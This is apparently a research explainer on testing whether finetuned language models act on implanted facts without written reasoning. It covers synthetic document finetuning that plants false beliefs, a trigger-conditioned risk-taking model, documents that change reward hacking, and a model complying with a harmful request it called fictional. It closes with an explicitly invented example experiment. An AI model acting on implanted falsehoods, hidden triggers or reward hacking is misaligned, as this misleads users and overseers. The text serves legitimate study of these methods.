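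Researchers finetuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on several tasks. In one, they trained the model on examples to always choose the safe option, or always the risky one, then tested whether it would describe itself as safe or risky. Two other tasks were the hidden cities and functions tasks from Treutlein and colleagues. The finetuning changed only one layer, so the researchers could see exactly what it added to the activations there.

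Wang and colleagues compared what the finetuned layer added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the additions lay along a single line, even though the passage was unrelated to the training. They then trained steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that experimenters add to a model's activations. These worked at least as well as finetuning, except on a task that no method solved. When they projected the direction learned by one cautious model onto its vocabulary, the top tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

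The evidence is strongest for general tendencies such as caution. For the cities and functions, the experimenters added the steering vector only at the tokens of the invented name. This changes what "City 12345" stands for, and the rest of the network can then use the information it already has about the real city. We would expect something similar if the model had learned the fact. The result also depends on restricting finetuning to one layer, since finetuning every layer hardly worked for the cities and functions. It isn't clear that ordinary finetuning produces such a simple shift.

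Finetuning on documents that state a fact can leave a similar trace. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on thousands of generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat a chosen claim as true. The researchers measured how this training changed a small model's average activations on ordinary web text. The change strongly encoded the claim, even though the web text was unrelated to it. When they added more of this change to the activations, the model wrote text that resembled its training documents.

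Models trained this way also mention the claim when it isn't relevant. A model taught that the drug Relyvrio did very well in clinical trials might bring it up when someone asks about careers in health policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced the problem by mixing in an equal amount of web text and starting each synthetic document with a special tag that the model wasn't trained to produce. Anyone testing behaviour should do the same, because otherwise the fact may appear in replies only because the model mentions it everywhere.

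### When the fact should not apply

Most facts are a reason to act only under certain conditions, while a general shift in behaviour should appear more widely. Experimenters can therefore include situations in which the fact is no reason to act. If the trained model still acts the same way in those situations, it probably isn't using the fact.

After reinforcement learning in the film-review experiment, the model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the descriptions helped the model find the reward but that it later ignored them. Without prompts naming other chatbots, the model would have appeared to still be using the fact.

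Sutradhar and Roger found a similar problem when they trained models to accept false facts placed in a tag in the prompt. When the tag was missing, models trained only on documents still asserted false facts 56% of the time with the lowest learning rate and 77% with the highest. So they added ordinary instructions to the training data, some with no tag, some with an empty tag and some with an irrelevant fact in the tag.

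Tests are even more useful when they include situations where the fact makes the opposite action better. Suppose a model has learned that an automated grader ignores comments in code while a human grader rewards them. If it uses this fact, it should write fewer comments for the automated grader and more for the human. A general preference for short code could explain the first result but not the second.

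But passing such a test doesn't completely rule out a constant shift. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding a single steering vector at the last token of every prompt reproduced this behaviour almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, so a constant shift can have an effect that depends on the rest of the prompt. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector makes the last token attend to the trigger when there is one.

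Behaviour that persists where the fact doesn't apply is good evidence that the model isn't using the fact, while behaviour that changes correctly is weaker evidence that it is. Experimenters with access to the activations can measure the average shift in activations on unrelated text, add it to the original model's activations and see whether the behaviour appears. They can also patch in a different fact and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

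### Measuring how deeply a model believes a fact

Studies of implanted beliefs test more broadly whether a model treats a claim from its finetuning like something it learned in its original training. Slocum and colleagues taught 24 false claims to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a contract, and others were absurd, such as a recommendation to bake cakes at 450°F.

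Three kinds of test measured how deeply the model believed the claim. In the generality tests, the model performed tasks affected by the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven, answered questions about the claim's consequences, and made rough estimates that depend on it. In the robustness tests, the model was told that its finetuning had included something false, or another model argued against the claim for four turns. The tests of internal representation used probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones.

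Synthetic document finetuning did well on all three, except with the most implausible claims. The probes usually classified the implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained partly on other implanted claims, still picked out most of the false ones, but not the most plausible.

With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, making the documents more varied hardly changed the answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on the indirect tests. As with the chatbots, repeating a fact in similar words may teach a model to recall it without teaching the model to act on it.

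High scores on the behavioural tests don't prove that a model believes a claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* describes an attempt to teach Llama 3.3 70B that honey spoils. A model that was only prompted to pretend the claim was true, with no finetuning, scored 100% on four standard measures of belief. It still scored nearly 100% under extra instructions meant to expose pretence. Slocum and colleagues, however, found that pretending models did poorly once they had to scrutinise their own reasoning. The two tests used different claims and prompts, so whether such instructions expose pretence may depend on the claim and the prompt.

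One proposed remedy is to choose a false claim that would make the model do something harmful, on the assumption that it won't cause harm just to play a role. In the same article's counterexample, the reasoning model R1 complied with a harmful request even though it had written in its reasoning that the setting was fictional.

### Which of these tests allow written reasoning

Belief tests usually measure whether a model accepts a claim, and for that purpose it doesn't matter if the model writes the claim down first. Most of these tests therefore allow written reasoning, so a high score doesn't show that the model uses the claim internally.

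| Test | Written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Tasks, consequences and estimates (Slocum and colleagues) | Allowed in the reply |
| Open questions, challenges and debates (Slocum and colleagues) | Allowed in the reply |
| Choice between the true and the false version (Slocum and colleagues) | Not requested |
| Comparison of two long descriptions (Slocum and colleagues) | Requested |
| Truth probes (Slocum and colleagues) | None needed |
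| All behavioural belief tests (Sutradhar and Roger) | Switched on |

Having the model choose between two versions of a claim comes closest to a no-reasoning test, provided the experimenter accepts only an immediate choice or reads the probabilities of the two options. But the question is about the claim itself, so it tests recall more than behaviour.

In Sutradhar and Roger's transcripts, a model was given a prompt containing the false fact that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, then asked how old the company was. Its reasoning first restated the founding date as something it remembered, then subtracted 1995 from 2023. Sutradhar and Roger count this as a success because the model didn't mention the prompt as its source, but it would fail a test of internal use because the model wrote the date before using it.

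Their internal measure used a Jacobian lens, a refinement of vocabulary projection that estimates how an activation affects the final output, to detect words such as "false" and "incorrect". These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact, but not when a finetuned model processed the fact it had been trained on. This suggests that the finetuned model didn't internally reject the fact, but it doesn't show that the model used the fact to choose an action.

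A multiple-choice format doesn't guarantee an immediate answer. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests models trained on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. Some of its questions offer two actions, one more aligned than the other, but the prompt includes an instruction to reason before choosing.

### How long outputs carry the fact

A model can state a learned fact early in a long reply and use it later. Slocum and colleagues taught a model that traders unconsciously prefer prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, then asked it to improve a trading program. The model began its reply with a plan to look for orders clustering around "Fibonacci retracement levels". It then cited the invented research and listed the levels as 23.6%, 38.2% and 61.8%. It wrote code containing 0.236, 0.382 and 0.618 only after that, so it could have copied the numbers from its own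 text.

The same thing can happen in less obvious places. A comment or variable name in code can state the fact before the line that depends on it. An agent (a model that takes a series of actions with tools) might search for "Fibonacci trading" in its first tool call and read those words before making its second. Its notes and file names also become input for later steps.

Scoring can make this problem worse by favouring replies that state the fact. Slocum and colleagues had another model judge the replies. On practical tasks, they told the judge to require specific details that the tested model couldn't have taken from the question, and to mark doubtful cases as ambiguous. They left ambiguous replies out of the score. On questions about consequences, the judge generally had to treat a reply that didn't mention the false claim as agreeing with the truth. These rules make sense for measuring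 belief, but they could easily miss a model that acted on the claim without stating it.

Experimenters can still use long tasks if they label where the fact first appears, as they would in written reasoning. But a model may write hundreds of tokens before the action that depends on the fact, and removing every hint of the fact from those tokens would change the task considerably.

### A fixed choice between balanced options

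A fixed choice avoids most of these problems. The prompt describes a situation and offers two options, and the model must name one immediately. Neither the situation nor the options should mention the fact. The options should be similar in length and about equally attractive to a model that hasn't learned the fact, which experimenters can check by testing the original model before finetuning.

Each action should be option A in half the trials and option B in the other half, because some models prefer one letter. If the aligned action were always A, a preference for A would look like good behaviour. The fact should also recommend each action equally often, so that a model that always chooses the same action scores 50%.

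The control model should learn the opposite fact from the same number of documents, matched in length and style, so that both models see the same names and subject matter. Training on the same topic can change behaviour in either direction. In preliminary work described in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents that discussed reward hacking by the Claude models without demonstrating it could increase or decrease reward hacking.

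The control documents have to describe a world in which the opposite is true. Reusing the original documents with a warning that they are false isn't enough. When Slocum and colleagues put such warnings at the top of their documents, the models still came to believe all but the most implausible claims.

When a test offers a fixed choice of actions, the model may pick the right one even if it would never have produced it unaided. The score therefore doesn't predict how often the model would act on the fact in ordinary use.

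### An invented experiment with 400 trials per cell

The following experiment and all its numbers are invented. A company stores files at two sites, Norrvik and Talgate. The experimenters finetune one copy of a model on varied documents saying that Norrvik erases all its files every Sunday night, while Talgate keeps its files. They finetune a control copy on documents saying that both sites keep their files. None of the documents advises where to store a file, because the model could memorise that advice.

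In each test prompt, it is Friday and the model must choose where to store a user's file. In half the prompts, the user needs the file on Monday, so Talgate is the better choice given the fact. In the other half, the file must be gone by Monday, so Norrvik is the better choice. Each site is option A half the time. There are 400 different prompts, 100 for each combination of purpose and order, and both models answer all of them with and without written reasoning.

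| Condition | Trained on the fact | Trained on the opposite | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning allowed | 82% | 50% | 32 points |
| No written reasoning | 61% | 51% | 10 points |

Each percentage is the share of trials in which the model chose the site favoured by the fact the first model learned. The control model learned that both sites keep files, so it has no reason to prefer either and should score about 50%. If it had instead learned that Talgate erases files and Norrvik keeps them, it would probably have scored below 50%, and the difference between the two models' scores would have combined the effects of two facts.

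Without written reasoning, the fact adds 10 points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.61 × 0.39 / 400 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 400) = 0.035, or 3.5 points.

The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 3 to 17 points. Because it excludes zero, it is reasonable evidence that the fact changed the model's choices without written reasoning. With only 100 trials per cell, the same percentages would have given an interval from about −4 to 24, which includes zero, so the experimenters could not have ruled out chance.

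Guessing would get half the answers right, so a score of 61% can reflect only occasional use of the fact. If the model always chooses correctly when it uses the fact and otherwise behaves like the control, it uses the fact in (61 − 51) / (100 − 51), or about 20%, of the trials. With written reasoning, the same calculation gives 64%.

With reasoning allowed, the fact adds 32 points, with a standard error of 3.2. The difference between the two conditions is 32 − 10 = 22 points, and its standard error combines the other two:

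√(3.2² + 3.5²) = 4.7 points.

The 95% interval is about 13 to 31 points, so the fact has a larger effect when the model can reason in writing.

Suppose a leak check finds that the trained model mentioned the erasures before choosing in 12 of its 400 no-reasoning replies (3%), and that the control model had no leaks. In the worst case, all 12 replies were right only because of the leak. Counting them as wrong lowers the trained model's score from 61% to 58%, so leaks can account for at most 3 points of the 10-point effect. The remaining 7-point effect has an interval from just above 0 to about 14 points, so even a small leak rate can matter when the effect is also small. The leaks probably account for less than 3 points, since the model would have chosen correctly in about half of those trials anyway.

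Written reasoning also brings extra computation, related facts and a more familiar way of answering, so the 22 points cannot all be credited to stating the fact. Replacing the reasoning with dummy text of the same length can separate some of these effects. If the dummy text raised the no-reasoning effect from 10 to 15 points, the content of the reasoning, of which stating the fact is only one part, could account for at most 17 of the 22 points.

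The balanced design also prevents a model from scoring above chance just by avoiding Norrvik. A model that avoided Norrvik in 90% of trials would be right 90% of the time when the user needs the file and 10% of the time when it must be gone, which averages 50%. But the model might have learned only to associate Norrvik with erasing files, not when the erasure happens. To test this, the experimenters can add prompts in which the user stores a file on Monday and needs it until Friday. The Sunday erasure is then irrelevant, so a model that uses the whole fact should choose each site about equally often. If it still avoids Norrvik, it is probably acting on the association alone.

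The intervals cover only chance variation between trials, assuming the trials are independent. They don't cover differences between finetuning runs, which could be larger. A second model finetuned on the same documents might learn the fact better or worse. Running 4,000 trials on the same two models would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show how much finetuning runs differ. The experimenters should instead finetune several copies of the model on each set of documents, as Berglund and colleagues did, and report how much the effect varies between them.
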